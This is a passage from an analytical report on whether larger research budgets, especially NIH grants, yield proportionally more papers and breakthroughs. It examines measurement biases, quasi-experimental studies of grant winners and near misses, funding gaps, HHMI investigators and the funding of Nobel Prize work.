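To deal with this, Mairesse and colleagues used instruments, which are variables that shift funding but should not affect output in any other way. Their instruments were the growth of national funding in the PI's field, the agency that made the grant, the PI's number of active grants, and whether at least two other agencies also funded the PI. For single grants, with the PI's other funding held constant, the elasticity rose from 0.33 to 0.43. Removing reverse causation should have lowered it, so the rise suggests that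 errors in the funding data, which lower the estimate, were the bigger problem.

Some of these instruments are doubtful. A PI funded by three agencies is probably having an unusually good few years, so the instrument may reintroduce the bias it is meant to remove. The number of grants can also affect output directly, because each grant brings its own reports and applications. Mairesse and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which federally funded faculty spent 42% of their research time on grant administration. The quasi-experiments on applicants who narrowly won or missed funding need fewer such assumptions.

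### Errors and gaps in the funding figures

Random errors in recorded funding flatten the estimated slope of output against funding. The records overstate some researchers' budgets and understate others', but output reflects the true budgets, so it appears to respond less to money than it does. If errors account for a quarter of the variation in recorded log funding, a true slope of 0.8 appears as 0.6.

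Such errors are common because agencies often record a grant in the year they award it, while the laboratory spends the money over several years. Mairesse and colleagues spread each grant's direct costs evenly over its length, which is better but still approximate. Comparing each PI with themselves over time makes the problem worse. A PI's budget usually varies less from year to year than budgets vary between PIs, so the same errors make up more of the variation. Part of the drop from 0.44 to 0.33 may therefore come from error instead of selection, in which case the 8% estimate of the difference in ability is too high.

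Errors in measuring funding could also make a perfect division of money look too concentrated. A true slope of 1 would appear as 0.84, Fortin and Currie's figure for papers in Canadian chemistry, if errors accounted for 16% of the variation in measured log funding. That is easily possible in a study that counted only one council's grants. Errors would have to account for 56% of the variation to reduce the slope to 0.44, which is hard to believe when the data come from a university's own accounts.

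Leaving out money from other sources usually lowers b too, as the Canadian and institutional examples showed, unless that money rises at least as fast as recorded money. Grants still show a benefit when the other money is counted. According to the literature review in *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of British researchers found that public grants added about one paper a year after accounting for private-sector grants.

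Shared grants are a bigger problem at the top of the funding scale. Suppose five scientists each spend $400,000 a year from a $2 million grant, and each publishes ten papers. If the records assign the whole grant to the leader but count only the leader's own papers, the leader appears to have $2 million and ten papers. Compared with an ordinary laboratory that has $400,000 and ten papers, the extra $1.6 million seems to have produced nothing. Dividing shared grants equally among the investigators reduces the error but does not remove it, as the case of the deans in the Quebec data showed.

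Equipment has a similar effect. A laboratory that buys a $1.5 million microscope in the middle of a five-year study appears to have an extra $300,000 a year, although the microscope may serve the whole department for fifteen years. Equipment that the university provides for free causes a different problem. In *Examining the Returns to Investment in Science*, an early draft of their study, Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2017) objected to NIGMS's use of the phrase "constant returns to scale", which in economics describes what happens when every input grows in proportion. In the NIGMS data, money changes but space and major equipment do not, so b can be below 1 for the same reason as when a PI's hours are fixed.

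The most serious downward bias probably comes from pooling cheap and expensive kinds of research. Suppose a paper costs $50,000 in one field and $200,000 in another, and returns are constant in both. In the cheap field, laboratories with $100,000 and $200,000 publish two and four papers. In the expensive field, laboratories with $400,000 and $800,000 publish the same numbers. When papers are plotted against funding on log scales, the slope is 1 within each field, but a line fitted to all four laboratories has a slope of only 0.2.

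Zheng and colleagues note that animal research costs more than cell biology, and that research on people carries extra regulatory costs. In their raw comparison, NIH's own laboratories at best matched outside grantees on clinical citations per dollar. After they adjusted for topic and for the PI's record and collaborations, NIH's laboratories did better than the grantees. Fitting each discipline separately, as Fortin and Currie did, removes much of the bias from such cost differences, but an ecologist who needs a ship still has higher costs than one who counts beetles.

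### Crediting papers to grants

Studies of single grants also have to decide which grant produced a paper. *Linking Publications to Funding at Project Level* (2020), which describes a dataset of papers from European Union projects, distinguishes three methods: using the acknowledgements in the paper, using the lists that grant holders send to the funder, or counting everything the PI published during the grant.

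Papers often lack funding acknowledgements. According to *Funding acknowledgment analysis* (2016), only 43% of the 2009 papers in Web of Science, a large index of journals, reported any funding. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) puts the share at 94% for the journal *Cell* but typically below 10% in economics, the other social sciences and the humanities. Missing acknowledgements do not change b if they are equally common for large and small grants, because they lower every grant's count by the same proportion. But authors may leave out a minor funder and name a prestigious one that contributed little. If the prestigious funder also makes the larger grants, b will be too high.

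When a paper acknowledges several grants, the analyst can give each grant full credit or divide the credit among them. Suppose a PI with one grant publishes five papers and a PI with four equal grants publishes twelve, each of which acknowledges two grants. The true slope of log papers on log funding is 0.63. If the analyst gives each grant full credit and then adds up the grants, the second PI appears to have 24 papers, and the slope rises to 1.13. Counting each paper once per PI avoids this double counting.

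Dividing the credit equally creates the opposite error. If a paper acknowledges a $2 million grant and a $50,000 grant, each gets credit for half the paper, and the small grant looks 40 times as productive per dollar. *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023), which divides papers this way between countries, calls the equal treatment of all grants a major caveat. Weighting grants by size would help, but no worldwide dataset of grant amounts exists.

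*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* links papers to grants through the university's payroll instead of acknowledgements. It credits a paper to a grant if the grant paid a doctoral student or postdoc who wrote the paper with the PI, and the paper came out in the year of payment or the two years after. When two grants paid the same student, they share the credit. In the draft's worked example, one student is paid by both grants and another by the second grant only. Each student publishes one paper with the PI, and both are coauthors with the PI on a third. The first grant gets credit for 5/6 of a paper and the second for 13/6, which adds up to three, so no paper is counted twice.

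By this method, 57% of the university's papers drew on more than one grant, and 52% drew on several grants over several years. In Zheng and colleagues' data, most papers acknowledge only one NIH project. The difference may arise partly because PIs at this university hold unusually many grants, but acknowledgements may also miss a good deal of the sharing between grants.

The payroll method misses papers that a PI wrote alone or with a technician, and it gives no credit to a grant that paid only for equipment. The smallest credit in the sample is 0.04 of a paper, so the analysis apparently leaves out grants in years when they earned no credit. If most of the omitted grants were small, small grants look more productive than they are, and the estimate of b is too low.

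Sharing credit may also explain one of the draft's main findings, that a 10% rise in a PI's other funding goes with 1.9% fewer papers from a given grant. Mairesse and colleagues attribute this to administration and competing demands on the PI's time. But if a second grant pays half of a student's salary, the first grant loses half the credit for the student's papers even if the student works as before. The finding is therefore weak evidence that extra grants harm existing projects.

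Output also depends on how many grants a PI's money is split into. In simulations from the fitted equations, a PI with $500,000 a year publishes 2.9 papers a year with two equal grants and 4.5 with five, though the average impact factor is lower with five. Mairesse and colleagues think PIs feel pressure to produce at least one paper per grant. Since better-funded PIs tend to hold more grants, part of the measured return to funding may come from the number of grants, which a funder could change without spending more.

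### Papers that come out late

A paper usually appears a year or two after the work, and later measures of success take much longer. Zheng and colleagues found a lag of about seven years for citations in clinical articles. Grant holders' publication lists often leave out papers that appear after the grant has ended.

A short study period lowers the estimated slope b if larger grants pay for slower projects. Suppose one laboratory has four times the budget of another and eventually publishes four times as many papers. If the study counts 80% of the smaller laboratory's papers but only 50% of the larger one's, b is 0.66 instead of 1. A short study period raises b when the small laboratories are new and have not yet had time to publish.

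Mairesse and colleagues obtained similar results with several publication windows, so ordinary delays between funding and publication probably don't affect paper counts much, though longer delays could matter a great deal for a large project that spends five years building an instrument.

### What papers and citations leave out

In June 2026 NIH asked for advice on replacing the measures behind most of these studies. Its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) said that current measures "rely heavily on individual-level indicators of productivity", such as publication counts and citations, and sought measurable indicators in seven areas, including reproducibility, data and software, training, and effects on public health. Yet the evidence of diminishing returns that NIH cited the same year to support a grant cap comes largely from studies of papers and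 citations. Good Science Project objects that these are rough proxies for NIH's aim, which is progress against diseases such as cancer.

NIH took comments on how to measure scientific impact until 19 August. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), 21 scientific societies argued that paper counts miss mentoring, the upkeep of shared datasets and successful replication. They wanted new indicators to supplement expert review, not replace it. The Association of American Medical Colleges also favoured a broader set of measures. In *Bayh Dole Coalition Comments on NIH RFI re Measuring Scientific Impact* (2026), a group that promotes the commercial use of federally funded research still regarded papers and citations as important measures of productivity and dissemination.

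Missing outputs bias b only if large and small laboratories produce them in different proportions. Large ones probably produce more shared tools and datasets, since these often need specialist staff. Suppose a laboratory with four times another's budget publishes 2.5 times as many papers. Its b is 0.66, but returns would be constant if its tools and data were worth 60% as much as its papers. Counting clinical use may also raise b, because NIH's larger in-house projects do better on that measure than on papers. The effect of counting training is harder to judge, because large groups train more people, but Xing and colleagues found that fewer of those trainees stayed in academia.

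Paper counts also reward volume. SPARC, an alliance of more than 190 libraries and academic organisations, warns in its *Response to Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) that counting papers encourages researchers to split findings into the smallest publishable pieces. If a PI splits findings more finely to show each funder a paper, b for papers rises even though the PI has done no more science. A PI who instead spends extra money on repeating experiments before publication will look unproductive. SPARC adds that researchers could game data sharing just as easily if funding depended on it.

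Citations are only a partial check. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) followed education researchers with grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). After winning a grant, they published more papers and so received more citations in total, but they did not receive more citations per paper or publish in more highly cited journals.

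When results are very uneven, the estimate also depends on how analysts summarise them. Suppose the most-cited paper has 10,000 citations in 2 of 100 small laboratories and in 6 of 100 laboratories with twice the money, and 100 citations in all the others. The median is 100 in both groups, which suggests that the extra money achieved nothing. The mean rises from 298 to 694, which corresponds to b = 1.22. A regression on logarithms, which gives less weight to extreme values, gives b = 0.27. Berg's 2010 curves used medians and most of the other estimates use logarithms, so both would understate returns if large laboratories had more of the rare successes. Means are more sensitive to extreme values, so one lucky paper in a small sample can change the result.

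### Papers written with AI

AI has weakened the link between papers and research effort. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) used word frequencies to estimate AI's contribution to grant abstracts. Among NIH grants that began in 2023 and 2024, those at the 75th percentile of estimated AI use produced about 5% more papers than those at the 25th, with no detectable increase in highly cited papers. They compared grants held by the same investigator, but the result is still a correlation. NSF grants showed no such difference.

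The effect on papers in general may be much larger. Qian and colleagues cite evidence that output has risen sharply on the main preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journals review them. They note that the increase at NIH is small by comparison. AI makes it easier to draft and revise a paper, but it does not directly remove other bottlenecks, such as collecting data and running experiments.

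If AI raised every laboratory's output by the same percentage, the slope b would not change. But if AI mainly saves time on writing, it may add a similar number of papers to each laboratory. Suppose one laboratory publishes five papers and another, with three times the money, publishes ten. The slope is 0.63. If AI adds three papers to each, the slope falls to 0.44, although neither has done more research.

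AI does not affect the NIH and Canadian studies described so far, because they used papers from before 2023, but it will affect any attempt to judge a new grant cap by comparing paper counts before and after the cap.

### How large the biases are

Economists have tried to measure the effects of both selection and errors in the funding data at only one university. Selection raised the slope for papers by 0.11, and the data errors lowered it by perhaps 0.10. These effects nearly offset each other, which suggests that simple estimates may be less wrong than the number of biases implies, although the two figures come from different comparisons, one of PIs and one of grants. The biases are less likely to offset each other in the best-funded laboratories, where shared grants, large equipment and selection matter most. The sizes in the table are rough, and several are based on the invented examples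 above.

| Source of bias | Effect on b | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Abler researchers win more | Up | About 0.1 for papers and up to 0.35 with journal impact; 1 − b if the funder divides money perfectly |
| Past output wins present grants | Up | Unknown; could produce a slope of 0.5 from no effect |
| Pooling cheap and expensive fields | Down | Large across fields, smaller within a discipline |
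| Random errors in funding | Down | Perhaps a quarter of b |
| Missing money from other sources | Usually down | Up to 0.3 where recorded grants are small |
| Shared grants credited to the leader | Down | Large among the best funded, small elsewhere |
| Equipment counted as research money | Down | Moderate; small if a separate agency pays for equipment |
| Full credit to every acknowledged grant | Up | Up to 0.5 if the analyst adds up a PI's grants; none if each paper counts once |
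| Equal credit to large and small grants | Down | Large for single grants, small for a PI's total |
| Short study periods | Usually down | Small for papers, up to 0.3 for slow projects |
| Missing tools, data and clinical use | Probably down | Unknown |
| Medians and logarithms | Down if large laboratories have more rare successes | Potentially the largest of all |
| AI-written papers | Probably down | None before 2023, growing since |

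## Quasi-experiments on winning or losing money

A funding cutoff works much like a lottery for the applicants closest to it. Reviewers score each application, and the funder pays for the best ones until the money runs out, so the lowest-scoring winner barely beats the highest-scoring loser. Applicants can't aim to land just above the cutoff, because nobody knows where it will be until the scores are in. If the narrow winners go on to publish more than the near misses, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It removes most of the selection and reverse causation that distort simple comparisons, but it doesn't correct for poor measures of output.

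At NIH, the funding line does not fully determine who gets a grant, because institutes fund some applications out of order and rejected applicants can revise and resubmit. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found that 96% of R01 applications on the winning side of the line eventually led to a grant, but so did 24% of those on the losing side. They therefore used the line as an instrument, dividing the jump in output at the line by the jump in the chance of funding. For example, if output rose by half a paper and the chance of funding by 50 percentage points, the estimated effect of a grant would be one paper. For R01s they also used the change in slope at the line, because successful resubmissions make the chance of funding fall gradually on the losing side.

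### R01 applicants near the line

Jacob and Lefgren's sample covered 54,742 R01 applications that 18,135 researchers sent to NIH between 1980 and 2000. It included only applicants with uncommon names, who were easier to match to their papers. The average grant was $1.7 million. Jacob and Lefgren also studied NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, which support young researchers for up to three years after their doctorate.

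| | R01 | Postdoctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in five years without the award | About 14 | 4.6 |
| Extra papers, regression with controls | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Extra papers, cutoff estimate | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Approximate increase | 7% | 20% |

Rejected applicants published about 14 papers in five years, and winning an R01 added about one more. The 95% confidence interval for the cutoff estimate runs from 1.07 fewer papers to 2.77 more, so the effect could be zero but is unlikely to be large. Citations rose by 8%, which is also compatible with no effect.

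Jacob and Lefgren tested the cutoff method by applying it to papers published before the application, which a grant cannot have changed. Applicants who won because of the funding cutoff had published 5.5 fewer papers over the previous ten years than comparable losers, so the cutoff estimate is probably too low. The ordinary regression estimate is probably too high because it doesn't fully account for differences in ability. The two estimates are close enough that the conclusion hardly depends on which is better.

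One paper for $1.7 million is far fewer than the five that Lorsch attributes to a first R01, but Lorsch's figure presumably includes every paper from the funded work, whereas Jacob and Lefgren counted only papers that the applicant would not otherwise have published. A funder that moved a PI's third R01 to a newcomer might therefore gain far fewer than the four papers that Lorsch's figures imply, if the newcomer would have published most of the five anyway.

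### Where the near misses found money

Jacob and Lefgren's main explanation is that near-miss applicants find other money. Suppose many funders look for the researchers who would produce the most with the next dollar, and they all know how much funding each researcher has. With diminishing returns, a good researcher who has just lost an R01 would produce more with that dollar than an equally good one who has just won it, so another funder supports the one who lost. The near-miss applicant ends up with nearly as much money as the winner, and the two publish nearly the same amount.

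If near misses replaced 80% of the lost $1.7 million, winning raised an applicant's funding by only $340,000. The 0.85 papers would then amount to 2.5 per million dollars instead of 0.5.

There is suggestive evidence that rejected applicants replaced the lost money. They received about $22,000 more than winners from the National Science Foundation over five years, which is tiny compared with an R01. Jacob and Lefgren also checked the acknowledgements in papers by a random sample of 500 applicants. The average paper listed 2.45 sources of funding, and papers by rejected applicants were no less likely to list at least one. Coauthors, smaller funders and universities apparently keep many projects going. But acknowledgements don't give amounts, so a small foundation grant counts as much as an R01. The data would also fit a simpler explanation, that extra money does little for researchers at this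 level.

Either way, the estimate compares an NIH grant with the applicant's next best option, so it does not measure the value of research funding as such. The next best option depends on other funders and on other people's NIH grants. If NIH cut its total budget, applicants who narrowly missed funding could not all rely on colleagues who had won grants. The method also misses any benefit that losers get from winners' discoveries, because that benefit narrows the gap between the two groups.

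The estimate also covers an unusual group. Applicants who lose and then win with a revised proposal end up funded whichever side of the funding line their first proposal fell on, so they don't affect the estimate. Many of the rest either failed twice or never reapplied, perhaps in some cases because they had other money, and a grant may matter less to them.

For the question of how large a laboratory should be, the biggest limitation is that the sample mixes new projects with renewals. Some unsuccessful applicants failed to get a first grant, some failed to add a second, and others lost a grant they already had. Jacob and Lefgren break down their results by age, sex and discipline, but they do not separate these cases. R01s added more papers for applicants under 45 than for older ones, which is consistent with a higher return early in a career.

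### A first grant

The fellowship results test early funding more cleanly, because few applicants reapply and the award is often their main source of income. The cutoff estimate of 0.86 extra papers in five years is almost the same as for an R01, at a small fraction of the cost (the stipend in 2003 was $35,000 to $50,000 a year). Fellows were 11% more likely to publish anything, so part of the gain came from people who might otherwise have stopped doing research.

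An early grant had a large effect on careers in the Netherlands. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol and colleagues (2018) studied recent PhDs who applied to a €2 billion programme. They compared the six applicants just above the threshold with the six just below, according to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a difference of €180,000. By early 2018 they were also 50% more likely to be professors, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018).

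According to Williams in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, part of the gap arose because the losers applied for less afterwards. *Early-career setback and future career impact* points out that if rejection drives out less determined researchers, early failure can be associated with later success among those who stay. A fair comparison therefore has to follow everyone who applied, including people who gave up.

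The Dutch results cover only funding and jobs, so they do not show that early winners did more science. But they suggest that large differences in later funding can grow from very small early differences. If so, some well-funded PIs are no more able than colleagues with much less funding, and a funder that evened out their budgets would lose less than it might expect.

In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) followed the careers and publications of 814 people who applied to the UK Medical Research Council for a first grant as PI between 2006 and 2016 and reached the final stage of review. They weighted winners and losers to match on age, earlier papers, earlier funding and other records, rather than using a cutoff. Winners later received more research income than losers, but published no more papers and received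 no more citations overall.

Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. This should make the replacement problem smaller than in the NIH data. It also removes some of the strongest rejected applicants, which would tend to make the grant look more effective, yet they still found no overall effect. Among women, winners received about a quarter of a standard deviation more citations than losers, while there was no detectable effect among men. The difference between the sexes is only 1.7 to 2 standard errors, depending on the citation measure, so it could be due to chance.

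### More money for a working laboratory

In *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, Sattari, Bae and colleagues studied changes in laboratory budgets rather than single wins and losses. They used payroll and purchasing records from 72 American university campuses to identify everyone paid from a PI's NIH grants, including people who never appeared as authors. They then found those people's papers. The data cover 10,202 laboratories, with average NIH funding of $362,198 a year in 2018 dollars.

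When a laboratory's funding rose by $100,000, three quarters of the additional direct spending went to employees. Nearly half of the rest went to partner institutions, which probably also spent it largely on staff. Research staff and faculty members other than the PI accounted for much of the growth, so larger laboratories had a more professional workforce.

To estimate the effect on papers, Sattari and colleagues compared each laboratory with itself over time, relating its papers in a given year to its funding in the three years before and the three years after. Money that arrives in 2015 cannot cause a paper in 2013, so a link between papers and later funding would be a sign of selection. When they compared different laboratories, papers were strongly related to later funding and only weakly to earlier funding, which suggests that laboratories that published more went on to receive more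 money. Within the same laboratory, the link with later funding was weak, and each extra $100,000 was associated with about 0.8 more papers. More than half of that increase came in the third year.

That is eight papers per million dollars, compared with half a paper in Jacob and Lefgren's cutoff estimate. Most of the difference comes from whose papers each study counted. Sattari and colleagues counted every paper by anyone the laboratory had paid, and the largest gains were in papers without the PI as an author. Papers that acknowledged the PI's grants rose by only 0.12 per $100,000. At that rate, a $1.7 million grant would add about two papers, which is within Jacob and Lefgren's range, although a dollar bought more in the earlier years they studied.

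For a funder, the true figure probably lies between these counts. Jacob and Lefgren miss papers that the applicant's staff wrote without the applicant. Sattari and colleagues include them, but a postdoc hired by one laboratory would often have published in another anyway. Their design is also weaker than one based on a funding cutoff, as they acknowledge, because NIH may direct money to laboratories that are about to become more productive.

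The 0.8 figure does not show whether returns diminish, because Sattari and colleagues fitted a straight line in dollars, which assumes that an extra $100,000 has the same effect in a laboratory with $200,000 as in one with $2 million. At the average laboratory, $100,000 is a 28% increase in NIH funding and 0.8 papers is a 3% increase in output, so the elasticity is about 0.11. This is much lower than the elasticity of the work that NIH paid for, because the laboratory's members also publish a great deal with other funding.

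They reported differences by institution and PI experience rather than by laboratory size. Universities in the top quarter for federal funding, enrolment and doctoral degrees accounted for most of the effect, and experienced PIs seemed to gain more from extra money than newer ones. If those PIs also have larger laboratories, this is some evidence against sharply diminishing returns. But the results could equally mean that a strong university helps any laboratory use money better.

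### A late or lost grant

Delays in renewing R01 grants provide a natural experiment in losing money temporarily. Between 2005 and 2018, more than a fifth of the R01s that NIH renewed had a funding gap of over 30 days. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax and census records to follow the staff of these laboratories and of others whose renewals arrived on time. NIH eventually renewed the grants in both groups.

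In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to leave US employment, a 40% increase. The effect was 6.1 points for students and postdocs, while faculty were unaffected. About half of the people who left US employment also seem to have left the country, and those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than colleagues without a gap. Gaps of more than 90 days had no larger effect than shorter ones, perhaps because staff start looking for work before anyone knows how long the gap will last. One PI told the researchers that a technician had already taken another job by the time the money came.

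Staff in laboratories with several R01s were no more likely to leave after a funding gap. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) found the same pattern in spending. Interrupted laboratories with one R01 spent about half as much as others over 16 months, and 96% less in the worst month, but laboratories with several R01s kept their spending steady. The estimated effect on papers was too imprecise to interpret.

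A second grant thus seems to act as insurance, a benefit that counting its papers would miss. These results don't isolate that benefit, because PIs with several R01s may also have better-established laboratories or richer universities. Bridge funding may also insure a laboratory more cheaply than another R01. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* suggests that NIH pay single-R01 investigators for up to six months after a grant expires and deduct the money from any renewal. Such funding would matter more if NIH spread its grants more widely, because more laboratories would depend on one R01.

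In 2025 NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Early-career researchers were among the hardest hit. R&D World's *Women early career scientists bore the brunt of 2025 NIH grant cuts* notes that they typically depend on a single grant, so the evidence from funding gaps suggests that their staff are the most likely to leave. *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients* (Shalev, Nowels and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,904 holders of NIH career-development awards and found that 18% were much less likely to continue in research than a year earlier. Neither study estimates how losing a grant affected researchers' output.

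*Science under Threat?* (2026) attempts a causal comparison, but for economists. After the US government's funding actions of 2025, their output did not fall significantly more at universities that rely heavily on federal money than at those that rely on it less. This is weak evidence about NIH grantees, because the study did not observe individual terminations and most economists need far less money than a biology laboratory. The result is also early. If losing money affects output on the same timetable that Sattari and colleagues found for gaining it, most of the papers lost to the 2025 terminations would have been published in 2028.

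### The missing estimate for a second or third grant

None of these studies compares PIs who narrowly won a second or third R01 with those who narrowly missed one, although the case for a grant cap depends on that comparison. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* comes closest with its analysis of PIs who hold several grants, but it covers only one university and some of its instruments are doubtful.

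NIH holds the records for a better study, but the cutoff method may not be precise enough. Jacob and Lefgren's estimate has a margin of error of about 1.9 papers. If a tenth of their applications had come from PIs seeking a third R01, the margin for that group alone would be about 6 papers, too wide to distinguish a grant that adds five papers from one that adds none.

The alternative is the randomised trial that Good Science Project proposes. It would randomly assign applicants to two tracks, one of which would put a "thumb on the scale" for new and single-grant investigators. Random assignment would make the two groups alike on average, including in characteristics that are not recorded.

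The trial would have to count output from all applicants in each track, not only the winners. An established PI who fails to win a third grant still publishes, probably more than a newcomer who wins a first one, so comparing winners alone would make the newcomers' track look worse than it is. PIs would also have to stay in one track for all their proposals, because otherwise someone who lost in the first track could apply in the second.

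A trial that counts every applicant must be very large. Among Jacob and Lefgren's R01 applicants, the number of papers published over five years had a standard deviation of 16. Suppose that NIH funds 13% of proposals, that favoring some applicants changes one award in five, and that each change adds four papers. The average difference between the tracks would be only 0.1 papers per applicant, and NIH would need about 370,000 applicants in each track to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for earlier output would reduce that number, but probably not by enough.

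A trial limited to close decisions would be far more practical. NIH could pair a newcomer with an established PI whose proposal scored about the same, fund one of them at random, and add up both researchers' papers. Detecting a difference of four papers would take about 1,000 pairs, and detecting a difference of one would take about 16,000.

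## Whether the best-funded labs produce more breakthroughs

The best argument for concentrating money is that a few discoveries account for most of the value of science. If one paper in a thousand is worth more than the other 999 combined, it hardly matters that a well-funded lab publishes fewer papers per dollar. A funder who relied on the estimates of b for papers could then make the wrong decision even if those estimates were all correct.

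Concentrating funding produces more breakthroughs only if a laboratory's chance of one increases faster than its funding. Fortin and Currie, who favour small grants, concede too much when they accept that concentration might be best if the chance of a major discovery simply increases with funding. Suppose a laboratory with $500,000 a year has a 1% chance of a breakthrough each year, and one with $2 million has a 3% chance. The richer laboratory is three times as likely to succeed, but four small ones would cost the same and produce an average of 0.04 breakthroughs a year instead of 0.03.

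The chance of a breakthrough could rise faster than funding if money made papers slightly better or more varied in quality. Suppose the quality of papers follows a bell curve, and a breakthrough is a paper good enough to rank in the top 1% of ordinary papers. If a laboratory's papers are half a standard deviation better on average, 3.4% of them will be breakthroughs. With four times the money and b = 0.5, the laboratory would publish only twice as many papers but make 6.8 times as many breakthroughs. Taking bigger risks would also help by making quality more varied. If the spread of quality grew by 20% and the average stayed the same, 2.6% of papers would be breakthroughs. The studies of NIH laboratories and of one selective university found little sign that money improves the average paper, so wider variation is the more promising way for funding to raise the chance of a breakthrough.

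Concentrating funding would also make sense if some discoveries were impossible below a certain scale. A funder would then have to support a few laboratories at that scale or give up on those discoveries.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research organisation, funds selected biomedical scientists. They stay at their universities and typically lead groups of 10 to 25 people. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared these investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on NIH funding. They followed 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and drew the comparison group from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields.

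HHMI chooses people who have recently done very well, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding. Before their appointment, its investigators had an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI investigators in earlier successes, NIH funding, career age and other respects. They dropped four investigators who had no close counterpart and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

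| Papers by citation rank | Effect of HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Top 25% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +97% |

The estimate for the top 1% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%. Still, the number of highly successful papers rose more than the number of papers in general, as it must if the argument for concentrating funding is right. The two groups' output stayed close for about three years after appointment and diverged only in the fourth or fifth year, so a shorter study would have missed the effect.

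HHMI investigators also published about 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower by citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the investigators took more risks. But they also published about 26% more papers in the comparisons that produced the flop estimates, which would lead to more flops even without extra risk. Flops per paper rose by only 4% to 9%, too little to distinguish from chance. The investigators' choice of topics is better evidence of exploration, because they worked on newer topics than the prize winners did and moved further from their own earlier subjects.

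HHMI's terms differ from NIH's as much as its budgets do. An HHMI appointment usually lasted five years, and scientists could change direction without asking permission. The first review was lenient, and output did not predict renewal until the second term. Scientists who lost their appointments received two more years of funding to wind down. Azoulay told MIT News that a scientist has to believe "that short-term failure will not be punished". A typical NIH R01 grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project.

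Azoulay and colleagues think HHMI's terms explain most of the effect, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the terms from that of the extra money. To do so, a funder could give some scientists HHMI's terms with an R01-sized budget, and others an HHMI-sized budget on R01 terms. HHMI investigators also trained an average of 1.1 future early-career prize winners each, against 0.2 in the comparison group, though talented trainees may have sought out HHMI laboratories.

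Mario Capecchi's career shows what flexibility can achieve with an ordinary grant. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised him to drop one of his three proposed projects, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize in medicine. If it had produced nothing before the grant came up for renewal, he would have lost his funding.

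The study also doesn't show that HHMI gets more breakthroughs per dollar. Its investigators produce 97% more top-1% papers, which is more per dollar only if the appointment raises a laboratory's total budget by less than 97%. Azoulay and colleagues describe HHMI's budgets as "relatively lavish" and say that its investigators publish no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. Some of the HHMI money replaces other grants, since investigators' NIH funding fell by about 35%. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the programme might not work as well on a larger scale, because it selects exceptional scientists and relies on other leading scientists to review them.

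### Japanese grants and emerging topics

Citations are a poor guide to new fields, which can take years to attract attention. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) instead identified new topics by the subject keywords that curators attach to papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. A keyword counted as emerging in a given year if its use was growing faster than that of 95% of keywords. It counted as highly successful if its use then grew at least tenfold in ten years. They matched these keywords to the papers of PIs who held 182,810 Japanese life-science grants that began between 1991 and 2013.

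PIs with larger grants generally used more emerging keywords, but doubling the grant did not double the number. Grants totaling less than 5 million yen (roughly $45,000) had the best return per yen. The average number of highly successful keywords per PI stopped rising at about 50 million yen ($450,000) and was lower above that. This suggests that large grants produced fewer successful new topics per yen, and perhaps fewer per laboratory.

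The figures for the smallest grants are too favourable, though, because Ohniwa and colleagues credited a grant with every emerging keyword its PI used over the next six years. Suppose a scientist would have used ten such keywords without any grant, and that a grant of 2 million yen adds one while a grant of 20 million adds ten. The small grant appears to yield 5.5 keywords per million yen and the large one only 1, although both added 0.5 per million. The study also left out papers by co-investigators and staff, and large grants have more of these people.

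In one category of large grants, Specially Promoted Research, PIs used the most highly successful keywords before the grant began, so the funder may have been rewarding past successes. A scientist can also use a keyword early without having started the field, for example by joining a new topic in its second year.

Another keyword study, *Scientific collaboration, research funding, and novelty in scientific knowledge*, found that funded European papers from 2008 to 2017 were less novel than unfunded ones. It compared papers with and without funding, so it is weak evidence about whether a large grant is better than a small one.

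### How prize-winning work was funded

Nobel Prizes are a more reliable sign of a breakthrough than keywords, but they are rare and usually come long after the work. *Sources of funding for Nobel Prize‐winning work* (Tatsioni, Vavva and Ioannidis, 2010) examined 93 papers behind the prizes of 70 laureates from 2000 to 2008. Of these, 65 listed a funding source, with 64 different sponsors among them. Some of the other work had no outside funding, particularly where an institution gave scientists protected time.

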